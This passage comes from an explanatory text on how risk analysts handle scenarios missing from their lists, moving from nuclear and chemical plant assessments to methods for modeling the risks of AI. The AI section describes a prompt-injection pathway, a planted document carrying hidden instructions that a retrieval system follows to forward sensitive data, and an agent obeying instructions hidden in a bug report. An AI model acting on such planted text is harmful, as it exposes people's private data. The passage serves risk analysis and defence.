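Another estimate uses past surprises instead of discarding them. Alan Turing developed it during his wartime work on codes, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953 as a method for studying animal species. After catching n animals, a naturalist wants to know the chance that the next one will belong to a species not yet caught. The Good–Turing estimate is

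P(new species) ≈ N₁ / n

where N₁ is the number of species that the naturalist has caught exactly once.

Suppose the hundred plants have reported 200 incidents and the analysts have sorted them into types, 18 of which have occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next incident will be of a new type is 18/200, or 0.09.

This works because each incident in the record can be treated as if it were the next one, with the other 199 as the known incidents. Eighteen of the 200 incidents are the only ones of their type, so 9 per cent would have been of a new type to somebody who knew only about the rest. The next incident should be about as likely to be of a type not yet in the record.

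The estimate also corrects the error that relabelling causes. The plants had 200 incidents in 1,000 system-years, or 0.2 a year, so new types should appear about 0.2 × 0.09 = 0.018 times a year. If the analysts had added every type to the list as it appeared, their residual category would have a count of zero, and the Jeffreys estimate would be 36 times lower. In the earlier example of 100 equally rare scenarios, about 37 would have happened exactly once in 1,000 system-years. Dividing 37 by 1,000 gives 0.037 a year, which is the true combined frequency of the scenarios that have not happened yet. For any mixture of rare and common scenarios, the number seen exactly once divided by the years of observation equals, on average, the combined frequency of those not yet seen.

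This agreement holds only if incidents are independent and each type's frequency stays constant. After an accident, engineers try to fix its cause, which breaks the second condition if they succeed. If every repair worked perfectly, no type would occur twice, and the estimate would be 1. That would be correct, because the next incident would certainly be of a new type, but incidents would also become rarer, so the average past frequency would overstate the future one. The estimate also varies by chance, since a count of 18 could easily have been 14 or 22, which would give 0.07 or 0.11.

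The estimate also depends on how the analysts define a type. A naturalist can usually rely on biologists' definitions of species, but analysts have no agreed definitions of incident types. If they treat every difference in time, temperature and equipment as important, all 200 incidents are of different types and the estimate is 1. If they use only two types, "equipment" and "people", and each has occurred many times, the estimate is 0. For a risk assessment, a sensible rule might be to put two incidents in the same type if the same safeguard would have prevented both. An incident of a new type would then be one that the existing safeguards may not stop.

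Even with good definitions, the result is only the chance that the next incident will be of a new type. All 18 of the single incidents might have been small leaks, in which case 0.09 would be of little use for judging the chance of a disaster. The analysts could count only serious accidents, but they would then have too little data. If there have been three, each of a different type, the estimate is 3/3, or 1. If there have been none, they cannot calculate an estimate.

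### How people judge "all other problems"

When analysts have too few events to count, they may ask experts to judge how much risk lies outside the list. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people make such judgments, using a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. They summarised the results in a later chapter, *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980).

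The full diagram had six main branches: the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, the engine and mischief. It also had a seventh, labelled "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start, and estimated how many of the delays were due to each branch. Some students saw the full diagram, and others saw one of two versions that each left out three of the six main branches. All the students were told that the main categories probably did not cover every possibility.

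Cars still fail for reasons that have been removed from the diagram, so students who saw a shortened version should have counted the delays from the missing branches under "all other problems". The table gives the average answers for the version without the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The third column shows the answers students would have given if they had moved all of those delays, and the fourth shows the result of ignoring the missing branches and scaling the remaining numbers up to 100.

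| Branch | Full diagram (93 students) | Missing delays moved to "other" | Missing branches ignored | Shortened diagram (29 students) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26.4 | 26.4 | 43.2 | 43.2 |
| Fuel system | 19.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 | 30.9 |
| Engine | 7.6 | 7.6 | 12.4 | 11.6 |
| All other problems | 7.8 | 46.8 | 12.8 | 14.0 |

The students put 14 delays in the last category instead of about 47. They answered almost as if the missing branches did not exist. The 26 students who saw the other shortened version, without the battery, the fuel system and the engine, did somewhat better but still assigned only 22.7 delays to "all other problems" instead of 61.1.

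Slovic and colleagues report that a second study replicated these results. It also found that people who saw a shortened diagram thought a car was less likely overall to fail to start. The missing branches therefore lowered people's estimate of the total, as well as distorting how they divided it among the causes.

The psychologists repeated the first test with professional mechanics, who had about 15 years of experience on average. Thirteen saw the full diagram and 16 saw the version in the table. The second group put 21.5 delays in "all other problems", compared with the 44.1 implied by the first group's answers. Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems a little harsh, because the removed branches accounted for about 38 delays in the mechanics' full diagram, and the mechanics moved 15.5 of these, or 41 per cent, to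 the last category. The students who saw the same version moved 16 per cent. Expertise may have helped, though the groups were small and the mechanics still left more than half of the missing delays out of the last category.

An error of this size would matter in a risk assessment. If experts judge that 14 per cent of the risk lies outside the list, analysts will multiply the listed risk by 1/0.86, or about 1.16. If the correct share is 46.8 per cent, they should multiply it by 1/0.532, or about 1.88.

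Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the same pattern among doctors. They described a 22-year-old woman with abdominal pain to 59 junior hospital doctors at Stanford. Half the doctors estimated the probabilities of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" an average of 50 per cent. The others had three more diagnoses on their list, including appendicitis. They assigned a total of 69 per cent to those three and "none of the above", which together cover the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average probability of gastroenteritis was 31 per cent with the short list and 16 per cent with the long one.

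Redelmeier and colleagues explain this with support theory, according to which people assign probabilities to descriptions of events, not to the events themselves. A more detailed description usually seems more probable, partly because it reminds people of things they had forgotten and draws their attention to things they already knew. Drawing attention to known possibilities can be enough to raise the probabilities people assign, as another test showed. Four groups of experienced doctors each estimated the probability of a different outcome for the same heart patient: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living for longer. The doctors did not need reminding that these outcomes were possible, but their average probabilities added up to 164 per cent.

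Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, set out to test three other possible explanations for the car experiment. The first is availability, meaning that people have trouble thinking of causes they cannot see. The second is ambiguity, since a student whose diagram has no battery branch might reasonably put a flat battery under "starting system". The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included the most important causes.

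If credibility were the whole explanation, the students' answers would be fairly sensible, because diagrams drawn by experts usually include the main causes. Redelmeier and colleagues give reasons to doubt that credibility fully explains their own results. The doctors who judged the heart patient knew that other doctors were judging different outcomes, so they had no reason to think that theirs was especially likely. In experiments outside medicine, the effect persisted even when people knew that the experimenters had chosen the possibility at random.

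These experiments show that people leave too little room for familiar causes that are missing from a list. The students failed to allow for ignition faults, which other students recognised as soon as they saw them on the diagram. A real residual category also contains scenarios that nobody would recognise. These are the hardest to allow for, and the experiments did not measure how people judge them.

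Redelmeier and colleagues recommend dividing broad categories into specific possibilities and comparing them at a similar level of detail. This helps with scenarios that somebody can name, but it can also exaggerate their probability, as in the total of 164 per cent. Slovic and colleagues warn that, outside the laboratory too, merely discussing an improbable danger can make it seem more likely. They cite the scientists who raised the remote risks of genetic engineering in the 1970s and soon regretted it.

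Comparing the list with a historical total, as in the example of the leaking pipe, does not require anyone to imagine the missing scenarios. Slovic and colleagues report that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir first fills, and that engineers typically do not calculate a failure probability for a new dam at all. Suppose that the engineers of one dam do calculate it, and that the causes on their list add up to 1 in 1,000. The historical figure is higher by

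1/300 − 1/1,000 = 0.0023

or about 1 in 430. Some of this gap may come from listed causes whose probabilities the engineers set too low, and their dam may be safer than average. But unless the engineers can explain why their dam is different, 1 in 430 is a reasonable first estimate of what their calculation has missed. For a new technology, there is no such total from which to subtract the list.

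## What "complete" can mean, and what the accident record shows

When there is no accident total to compare a list with, a decision-maker usually has to rely on the analysts' assurance that the list is complete. Analysts are often uneasy about giving that assurance. In *The Challenges (and Opportunities) Facing the Risk Sciences*, a keynote address to risk analysts, Garrick (2018) singled out incompleteness as the main criticism of quantitative risk analysis. He said that analysts know how to do more complete assessments but choose not to, often because the regulations don't require it.

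The critic of the Reactor Safety Study complained instead about scenarios that nobody had thought of. Extending an assessment to cover earthquakes would partly address Garrick's complaint but not the critic's. The two mean different things by "incomplete", and a claim of completeness is just as ambiguous.

### Four claims of completeness

Analysts who call a list complete could be making any of four claims.

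| Claim | What would show it false | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| **Logical:** a residual category holds everything not listed | No accident could | Making the probabilities add up, and reserving a place for an allowance |
| **Relative:** the list covers every departure from a stated description of success | A departure from that description that fits no category | Checking a design against its stated requirements |
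| **Practical:** the list includes every scenario that would change the result or the decision | An omitted scenario large enough to change it | Approving a plant, or choosing between options |
| **Procedural:** the analysts followed a recognised search procedure | Evidence that they skipped a step | Accepting an assessment for review |

Logical completeness is the safest claim, since no accident can disprove it, but it is also the least useful. A row for "anything else" doesn't help the cooling tank's owner decide whether to buy a second backup pump.

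An event tree is logically complete in a limited sense even without the extra row, because each branch point is a yes-or-no question. The four rows that follow "main pump stops" therefore account for all 0.1 stoppages a year. A fault tree has no such check, so if the analysts leave out one cause of a dry jacket, the total will be too low and they can't detect the omission from the arithmetic.

Relative completeness depends on the description of success. If the description requires the jacket to stay intact, a list without a burst jacket is incomplete. But the list can leave out warm water killing fish and still be complete if the description never mentions the river. In that case, meeting every stated requirement would not guarantee a result that everyone would accept. A manufacturer can reasonably promise this kind of completeness to a customer who has read and agreed to the description,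 but the promise is worth much less to people downstream.

A regulator needs practical completeness, which depends on the decision. The tank's event tree gives 0.00783 releases a year. Suppose the analysts left out floods, which would add 0.001. If the legal limit is 0.01, the tank passes with or without floods, so the list is complete enough. If the limit is 0.008, the tank passes only because the analysts left out floods.

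In their 1978 review, Lewis and colleagues called mathematical completeness impossible and wrote that what matters is being able to show, with reasonable assurance, that only small contributions are missing. A real reactor has perhaps billions of possible paths from a first failure to a final outcome, and any method of analysis can cover only a manageable subset. They did not think this discredited event trees and fault trees, and they considered it a mistake to call the trees fundamentally flawed, because the trees simply apply logic.

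The reviewers were less satisfied with how the Reactor Safety Study had applied the method. They were not convinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as the study concluded. They also pointed out that yes-or-no branches suit a valve that is open or closed better than one that leaks, and suit fires badly because fires vary in severity and in how soon people put them out. A tree can therefore include both outcomes at every branch point and still describe a fire poorly. The reviewers could not tell whether the study's accident probabilities were too high or too low, but they were sure that the study had greatly understated the uncertainty.

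Procedural completeness is the easiest claim to audit because the auditor need not know what is missing. The American Nuclear Society's standard for reactor risk assessments, ANS (2022), sets requirements for analysing accidents at reactors that are producing power. The only hazards it explicitly excludes are deliberate attacks, such as sabotage and terrorism. An assessment could therefore meet every requirement and still omit sabotage and all accidents that begin while the reactor is shut down.

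A shared procedure at least makes some omissions predictable. Someone comparing two assessments that follow this standard knows that neither has to cover sabotage. The danger is that the owner treats compliance as the goal. Garrick argues that compliance should never be the strategy, because every plant has peculiarities, some hidden, that the regulations may not cover.

### Omissions with a name and omissions without one

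NUREG-1855, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Guidance on the Treatment of Uncertainties Associated with PRAs* (2009), addresses missing scenarios in probabilistic risk assessment (PRA), the nuclear industry's name for quantitative risk assessment. The 2017 revision defines completeness uncertainty as uncertainty from contributors to risk that the model does not account for. It distinguishes this from parameter uncertainty, such as doubt about how often a pump fails, and from model uncertainty, which arises when experts have several ways to represent something and none is clearly the most correct.

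The guidance adds that a lack of completeness is not in itself an uncertainty. An owner who leaves earthquakes out of an assessment knows that they are missing, but not how much risk they would add.

The NRC divides completeness uncertainty into known and unknown types. Analysts may knowingly leave something out because no method exists for analysing it, because they have limited time and money, or because they believe its contribution is negligible. Under the NRC's guidance, they can address these omissions by extending the model or by doing a bounding analysis, which uses pessimistic assumptions to show that the missing item cannot matter much.

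The floods missing from the tank's scenarios can illustrate a bounding analysis. Suppose local records show that water reaches the pump house no more than once in 500 years, or 0.002 times a year. The analysts assume that every flood causes a release, without studying what a flood would do to the pumps. This raises the total from 0.00783 to at most 0.00983 a year. If the limit is 0.01, the tank passes and the analysts can leave floods out, but if it is 0.009, the bound is above the limit and they have to model floods properly to find out whether the tank passes.

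The NRC accepts that bounding works only for known omissions, and it relies on other protections, such as safety margins, for unknown ones. At the tank, engineers could install a reservoir of cold water large enough to quench the whole batch. It would work whether the cooling had failed because of a closed valve, an interlock or something nobody had imagined, but it would not help against an unlisted harm unrelated to overheating.

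The boundary between known and unknown incompleteness is less clear than this suggests. Oddly, the 2017 guidance gives unrecognised phenomena as an example of known incompleteness. An earlier NRC draft groups them with factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method of including, which makes more practical sense. Analysts know that equipment ages, but they cannot do a bounding analysis if they cannot agree on how to calculate the effect of ageing, or even on an upper limit for it.

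The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, also complains about ageing. It objects that plant risk studies assume ageing does no damage, although ageing materials had killed four workers, and that they assume reactor pressure vessels cannot fail, although embrittlement had forced the Yankee Rowe plant to shut down. These are known omissions, and the NRC concedes in its guidance that risk assessments typically do not address ageing. The group's other complaint is that the studies assume workers make far fewer mistakes than they do. This error is different because the studies include the scenario but give it too low a frequency.

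Some risk analysts would abandon the term "completeness uncertainty". They imagine a hamlet of 50 people at the mouth of a Norwegian fjord, where a rockslide could cause a huge wave. A simple model predicts two deaths if the warning system works and 40 if it fails. The model leaves out fishing boats, cruise ships and undersea landslides. One analyst might call a list complete if it contains every danger she knows of, while another might also require whatever a reviewer suggests. Adding an "other" category makes any list complete, so in their view the term no longer describes anything.

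What remains is the possibility that the model's prediction will be wrong. If G is the number of deaths the model predicts and Z is the number that occur, the model error is

M = G − Z

If the warning works but ten fishermen die along with two villagers, M is 2 − 12 = −10. Before leaving anything out, the analysts should ask how large M could be and how strong the knowledge behind that judgement is. They would include the fishermen because the error could be large and the model is easy to change, even though a boat is very unlikely to be there when the wave comes. They would also start the event tree with "wave" instead of "rockslide", so that it covers submarine landslides and any other cause of a wave.

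Starting with the wave is an improvement because it covers causes that nobody has listed. The case for dropping the term is weaker. Asking about M works for a danger that has already been named, such as fishermen, much as a bounding analysis does. For a danger nobody has thought of, analysts have no better basis for judging M than for estimating the residual category. A regulator also has a practical reason to keep the distinction between known and unknown omissions, because it can order an owner to add earthquakes to an assessment but not something that neither of them has imagined.

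### Three nuclear accidents

After a major accident, people often ask whether experts had foreseen it. For Browns Ferry, Three Mile Island and Fukushima, the answer is more complicated than yes or no.

In March 1975 a worker at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama used a candle to look for air leaks around electrical cables and set fire to the foam that sealed the gap. The fire damaged more than 1,600 cables and disabled one reactor's emergency cooling systems. Operators improvised with other pumps to keep its core covered with water.

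The draft Reactor Safety Study listed large electrical fires but did not quantify them, so they added nothing to the total risk. It also left out the improvised rescue. Lewis and colleagues considered the study's failure to credit human adaptability, as at Browns Ferry, a major source of overestimation. An incomplete list of scenarios can therefore make the risk look too high. Garrick asks analysts to describe recovery scenarios as carefully as they describe damage to the core.

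The March 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, began when the pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped. Pressure in the reactor rose, and a relief valve opened and then stuck open. A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument misled them into believing that the reactor contained too much water, so they cut back the emergency supply, and about half the core melted.

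The Reactor Safety Study had included stuck valves and concluded that small losses of coolant and human errors were important contributors to the risk. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues complained that the NRC's research and regulatory priorities did not adequately reflect this finding. The study's scenarios therefore covered the accident in broad terms, but the people who could have acted on them had not given it enough weight.

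The study did not describe the Three Mile Island accident in detail. It had modelled a reactor from a different manufacturer, whose relief valve opened less often, and its analysis of human error concentrated on operators who failed to do something necessary. It did not describe operators who switched off the water protecting the core because they believed there was too much of it. Whether analysts had "included" the accident depends on how broad a category counts as a match. The operating record was a better source. In 1977 the same kind of valve had stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant of the same make as Three Mile Island. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water, but they noticed the open valve in time.

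The Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan lost its outside power supply in the March 2011 earthquake. A tsunami about 14 metres high then flooded its emergency generators and switchboards, and three reactor cores melted. The owner, Tokyo Electric Power, had prepared the plant for a wave of about six metres.

The loss of power and the tsunami at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011 were both known exclusions. A total loss of alternating current had long been a standard scenario in American risk assessments. In Japan, official design guidance from 1990 said that designers did not need to consider a prolonged loss, because they could expect someone to restore the power lines or start a generator. In 2008, engineers at the plant's owner, TEPCO, calculated that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site. The company doubted the assumptions behind the figure and asked for more research, and it had not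 built new defences when the tsunami struck.

The accident also struck several reactors at once, whereas analysts usually assessed one reactor at a time. Garrick's list of what he would want a complete assessment to cover includes accidents at multiple units and damage to roads, power supplies and communications. Analysts already knew how to begin assessing multiple units, since a 1983 assessment of the Seabrook plant in New Hampshire, which Garrick had worked on, included a section on the risk of a two-unit station.

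The strongest candidate for an unforeseen scenario is the way Unit 1 lost its cooling. Valves in the emergency cooling system closed when their control circuits lost power, as their designers had intended, and blocked the cooling that the reactor needed. Garrick attributes this to a failure to fully understand how the valves' safety logic would behave under degraded conditions.

None of the three accidents as a whole came from an entirely unknown danger. This is a reason to doubt claims that nobody could have foreseen a disaster, but it does not prove that unknown scenarios are rare. Three accidents are a very small sample. Investigators also search for earlier warnings after an accident, and they will nearly always find one if they accept broad categories. A fair test would also count equally strong warnings that were not followed by an accident.

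Listing a scenario also gives no protection unless somebody acts on it. The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) notes that an existing risk analysis contained recommendations that could have reduced the risk of the *Columbia* shuttle accident.

### Adding fires and earthquakes

The Reactor Safety Study used Surry, in Virginia, and Peach Bottom, in Pennsylvania, as its model plants. The NRC studied both again in a 1990 report on severe accidents, this time with detailed calculations for fires and earthquakes. The table gives the 1990 study's average estimates of the number of core-damaging accidents per million years of operation. The study used two estimates of how often strong earthquakes occur, one from a government laboratory and one from an industry institute.

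| Cause of core damage | Surry | Peach Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| Failures inside the plant | 40 | 4.5 |
| Fires | 11 | 20 |
| Earthquakes, industry estimate | 25 | 3.1 |
| Earthquakes, laboratory estimate | 120 | 77 |
| Total, depending on the earthquake estimate | 76 to 171 | 27.6 to 101.5 |

An assessment limited to failures inside the plant would have understated the total by a factor of 6 to 23 at Peach Bottom and 1.9 to 4.3 at Surry. Under the 1978 reviewers' factor-of-two standard, whether leaving out fires and earthquakes at Surry was significant depends on which of two groups of earthquake experts one follows. Analysts may therefore be unable to agree on whether a list is complete in the practical sense, even when they know exactly what is missing.

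The estimate Rasmussen's team made after Browns Ferry comes to roughly ten core melts from fire per million reactor-years. Fifteen years later the estimates were similar, at 11 and 20. But at Peach Bottom the estimate for all failures inside the plant was now so low that the fire estimate was more than four times as high.

Part of that fall came from better data and methods, but engineers also fix the problems that an assessment reveals. Lewis and colleagues report that the largest contributor the study found for Surry's type of reactor was a problem with check valves, which had already been dealt with at the affected reactors by 1978. Repairs like this reduce the listed risk but not the unlisted risk. If a plant has 50 units of listed risk and 10 of unlisted risk, the omissions make up 17 per cent of the total. If engineers cut the listed risk to 5, the plant is far safer, but the omissions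 now make up 67 per cent. A list that was once complete enough can therefore become inadequate even if nobody discovers a new danger.

Operating experience provides a rough check on the total. By the time of Fukushima, the world's power reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years and had suffered at least three major accidents in which a core melted, including Chernobyl. At the Reactor Safety Study's rate of one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the expected number is 0.7, and the chance of three or more is about 4 per cent. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the study analysed two American plants and Chernobyl was a Soviet reactor of a very different design. The count also doesn't show whether scenarios were missing or were included with too low a frequency.

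### When several teams analyse the same plant

Another way to test a list is to give the same plant to several teams and compare their results. The largest exercises of this kind for chemical plants took place in Europe. In the ASSURANCE project, which reported in 2002, seven teams analysed the risks of one ammonia storage facility, with tanks, pipes and equipment for loading and unloading. The coordinators then broke the assessments into smaller steps to find out why the results differed.

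The teams differed widely on how often the same accidents would happen and how much harm they would do. Those that used probabilities still agreed well on which scenarios were most important. But teams that ranked scenarios by consequences alone could reach completely different conclusions from teams that also considered likelihood. If an owner had dropped the lower-ranked scenarios, the choice of approach could have determined which dangers the assessment left out, even if every team had started with the same list.

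Agreement between teams looks like evidence that little is missing. Biologists use a similar idea to estimate the size of an animal population from two separate catches. Suppose one team finds 40 scenarios at a plant, a second team finds 30, and 24 appear on both lists. The second team found 24 of the first team's 40, or 60 per cent. If it found 60 per cent of everything, its 30 scenarios imply a total of

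40 × 30 / 24 = 50

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 24 = 46 different scenarios, so only four seem to be missing.

This calculation assumes that the teams search independently and that every scenario is equally easy to find. Suppose the plant really has 100 scenarios. Fifty are of a kind that engineers learn about in training, and neither team would ever consider the other 50. The first team finds 80 per cent of the familiar scenarios, which is 40, and the second finds 60 per cent, which is 30. If they search independently, 0.8 × 0.6 × 50 = 24 scenarios appear on both lists. The lists have the same lengths and overlap as before, but 54 scenarios are missing instead of four.

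Agreement between teams therefore shows that a method gives repeatable results and that they have probably found most of what people like them can find. Disagreement is more conclusive, because if one team lists a scenario that the other missed but accepts as real, the second list was incomplete. Haimes's four teams, whose subtopics hardly overlapped, are an example.

Studies that measure the share of hazards a HAZOP team finds face the same difficulty, because they need to know the total number of hazards. Researchers can combine the results of several methods to get a total, but it will leave out any hazard that all the methods missed. They can instead use the accidents that happen later, which do not depend on what analysts imagined, but a plant may run for decades without the rare accident that matters most.

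Counting hazards also gives each of them the same weight. The HAZOP team at the fertilizer plant recommended 436 actions but missed one that mattered for the hydrogen fire. If the plant needed only those 437 actions, the team found 99.8 per cent of them. A manager who read only that percentage would have little reason to worry about a fire.

Teams check each other best when they know different things. The National Academies advise anyone who relies on expert opinion to find out how the organisers chose the experts and how far they represent the range of views in their field. Peer review of nuclear risk assessments does not guarantee such variety. The NRC considers an approach credible if it has a sound technical basis that the relevant technical community would broadly accept, and it defines that community as people with explicit knowledge and experience of the issue. Such reviewers are well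 placed to find mistakes in an analysis of pumps and valves, but they are likely to have learned from the same accidents, and to follow the same standard, as the analysts whose scenario list they are checking.

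## How AI risk models build their scenario lists

Nuclear analysts can study past accidents and a plant with a fixed design, although those who have all studied the same accidents may share blind spots. People who model the risks of advanced AI often have neither. The catastrophes that worry them most have not happened, and one AI system may write software for one user and answer medical questions for the next. Several groups have nevertheless adapted methods from reactor safety to AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) discuss these attempts in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, written after a workshop with 22 experts, and say that the field has no consensus on best practice.

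The models differ in what they use as a success scenario, how they divide the scenario space, whether and how they account for unlisted scenarios, and what their authors say about completeness.

### Taxonomies, samples and partitions

Published lists of AI risks contain very different kinds of entries. Suppose a company lets an AI agent, a program that plans and carries out tasks with little supervision, edit its software. The table shows how three kinds of list might describe what could go wrong.

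| Kind of list | Example of an entry | Can analysts add up the frequencies? |
|---|---|---|
| Taxonomy of harms | Loss of confidential data | No, because one incident can cause several kinds of harm |
| Representative scenarios | The agent obeys instructions that an outsider hid in a bug report, and sends customer records to a stranger | Yes, if the scenarios don't overlap, but the total leaves out every scenario that nobody chose |
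| Partition | The agent makes a harmful change, and somebody reverses it in time | Yes, and the total covers the whole scenario space |

A taxonomy of harms classifies consequences rather than the courses of events that lead to them. If an AI agent sends customer records to a stranger, the customers lose their privacy and the company loses money and its reputation. A taxonomy with a heading for each of these harms would list the same incident three times. A heading such as "loss of confidential data" also doesn't show how the data was lost, for example through a hidden instruction, a stolen password or a careless employee. In Kaplan's terms, such a taxonomy is closest to a list of end states. Analysts could draw a fault tree from each heading, but they would still have to find the scenarios.

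In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) reviewed existing classifications of AI risk and combined them in a database and a taxonomy of their own, which they have since updated. Jackson and colleagues observe that many of the repository's entries overlap. Overlap is acceptable in a collection of other people's proposals, but it means the number of entries under a heading reflects how much attention a risk has received, not how likely it is. Like any combination of lists, the repository also omits any risk that none of its sources include.

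### Scenarios built from what a system can do

One way to get from a taxonomy to scenarios is to classify the AI system as well as the harms. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero et al., 2025) starts with four categories of "aspects". Capabilities are what the system can do, such as planning. Domain knowledge is its knowledge of particular fields, such as cybersecurity. Affordances are the inputs, settings and surroundings that let it act, such as internet access. Impact domains are the parts of human life, society and nature that it could harm. Below these categories, the taxonomy branches through three more levels to individual hazards.

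The assessors search it in several ways. In a bottleneck analysis, they imagine one aspect at the highest level that is plausible for the system, hold the others fixed, and ask what harm becomes possible. They also consider aspects in pairs, because knowledge of cybersecurity may be harmless in a system that cannot connect to anything. Each hazard they find becomes part of a pathway with six elements. Wisakanto and colleagues give the example of an AI system that looks things up in a store of documents:

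1. **Source aspect:** the system can add outside documents to its store.
2. **Hazard close to the source:** an attacker could plant a document that contains hidden instructions.
3. **Intermediate step:** the system takes in the document.
4. **Propagation:** the system retrieves the document while answering a routine question, and follows the instructions.
5. **Hazard close to the harm:** the system forwards sensitive data to somebody who should not have it.
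6. **Terminal aspect:** people's privacy and security suffer.

Assessors can build a pathway forwards from a source, as in an event tree, or backwards from a harm, as in a fault tree. They then place the pathway's likelihood and severity in broad bands, such as orders of magnitude, because they have no failure records to support more precise estimates.

The framework asks assessors to consider hazards of both incompetence and competence, though it does not begin with a written S₀. A hazard of incompetence arises when the system fails to do something people want, so assessors could identify it from any description of the plan. A hazard of competence arises when the system succeeds at something people do not want. As with Leveson's chemical plant, S₀ excludes such a hazard only if it includes constraints as well as a plan. Wisakanto and colleagues think hazards of competence will do more harm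 and are harder to predict, so an S₀ that described only the system's intended tasks would miss much of what worries these researchers.

Wisakanto and colleagues deliberately let the categories overlap, so they form a cover rather than a partition. Every pathway also runs from a source to an impact domain, so it belongs under at least two of the four main headings. Analysts therefore cannot simply add up the risks under the headings, just as they cannot in Haimes's diagram of the water utility.

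Jackson and colleagues contrast this method with sampling a few preselected scenarios. Wisakanto and colleagues themselves call it guided sampling, which describes its lowest level more accurately because, although the four main categories are fixed, the individual hazards are examples that assessors must supplement for each system.

The search also becomes less systematic as combinations get larger. A hypothetical system with 40 aspects would have 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. For groups of three or more, Wisakanto and colleagues recommend collecting threats that people already know or can imagine instead of working through every combination. Yet one of their examples is an attack that requires all three of advanced reasoning, detailed knowledge of cybersecurity and privileged access to a computer system. An assessor who examined every pair could still miss it.

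### Nine attacks and the grid behind them

Other analysts give up breadth to model a few scenarios in detail. In an extreme case, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025) used a single scenario, in which criminals attack a large corporation, and estimated the probability of success for only one of the scenario's six components.

The AI risk management organisation SaferAI has since led work on a larger set. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) describes a general six-step procedure that starts with choosing the scenarios, and presents it as a "minimum viable product". Murray, Quarks and colleagues applied the procedure to cyberattacks in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025). They cite Kaplan and Garrick for the idea of dividing risk into distinct scenarios, and start by classifying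 attacks by attacker, target and method.

Attackers range from amateurs (level 1) to the most capable state agencies (level 5). Targets fall into four groups, and the methods include phishing, ransomware and sabotage of industrial equipment. Murray and colleagues name six methods, so the grid of attackers, targets and methods has at least 5 × 4 × 6 = 120 cells. They chose nine scenarios from it. The table arranges these by attacker and target, with a dash where a combination has no scenario.

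| Attacker | Businesses with money or data | Government, defence and communications | Energy, water and industry | Transport and emergency services |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | Phishing | – | – | – |
| Level 2 | Data theft; stealing access to computers | – | – | – |
| Level 3 | Denial of service; ransomware against small firms; ransomware against large firms | – | – | – |
| Level 4 | – | – | Sabotage of small facilities; sabotage of large facilities | – |
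| Level 5 | – | Espionage | – | – |

Only 5 of the 20 combinations contain a scenario, and the last group of targets has none. A dash can have different meanings because Murray and colleagues left attacks out for several reasons. They favoured attacks that had been common in the past, and removed those that they considered unrealistic, that were very similar to another on the list, or in which they expected AI to make little difference. An unrealistic attack adds almost nothing to the total risk, but a near-duplicate can add as much as the scenario that stays on the list.

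The reference point for these models is a baseline in which attackers get no significant help from AI, rather than a success scenario. Since this baseline already includes a great deal of crime, the models measure uplift, the additional damage when attackers do use AI. Within each scenario, Murray and colleagues describe the steps that must all succeed for the attack to work, so a failure at any step is a good outcome for the defenders. Together, the steps form the attacker's success scenario, similar to the one an analyst writes when asking how to make something go wrong on purpose.

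The expected damage per year is

attackers × attempts per attacker × probability of success × damage per successful attack

Suppose that 100 attackers each make 10 attempts a year, that 2 per cent succeed, and that each success costs the victim $50,000. The baseline is then $1 million a year. If AI lets each attacker make 15 attempts and raises the success rate to 3 per cent, the damage is

100 × 15 × 0.03 × $50,000 = $2.25 million

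Two 50 per cent increases have more than doubled the damage. The formula also counts a partly completed attack as a complete failure, although a thief who has copied only some of the files may still be able to sell them.

The rules for choosing scenarios affect what the results can show. Murray and colleagues estimate that the best AI systems at the time of their study increased the risk in seven of the nine scenarios. They had already removed scenarios in which they expected little uplift, so the result does not mean that AI worsens seven-ninths of all kinds of cyberattack. Because they favoured attacks that had happened before, the list is also weakest for attacks that AI makes possible for the first time. For example, they excluded amateur attacks on critical infrastructure as unrealistic, but AI could make such attacks realistic. The paired scenarios partly address this by testing whether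 AI helps attackers reach larger and better-defended targets, but they do not test whether it helps an amateur attack critical infrastructure such as a waterworks.

Extending the nine results to other attacks would require weights, which are estimates of how many attacks each scenario represents. Suppose the ransomware scenario represents 300 attacks a year in which criminals break in through a company's public website, and criminals use a stolen password in another 600. Modelling only the website attacks saves work but covers a third of the total. Analysts could multiply the result by three if both kinds of attack did the same damage and AI helped equally with both. The selection rules identify scenarios worth studying but do not supply these weights. Murray and colleagues offer their comparisons as a proof of concept and advise against basing decisions on their exact figures for now.

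Attacks that spread between victims add another difficulty. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) argues that a model of one system should account for attacks that spread to other systems. An attack that starts at a bank's software supplier and reaches a power company falls into two target groups, so the grid may not be a partition even before anyone selects scenarios from it.

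Another proposal that Jackson and colleagues review comes closer to a partition. It uses a Bayesian network, a diagram of variables in which the probability of each variable depends on the ones that point to it. Analysts choose variables such as the strength of the defences, rather than following particular attacks. The combinations of these variables' values do not overlap, and together they cover every scenario that can be described with those variables. As with the factors affecting a nuclear waste repository, the network cannot represent a variable that nobody included.

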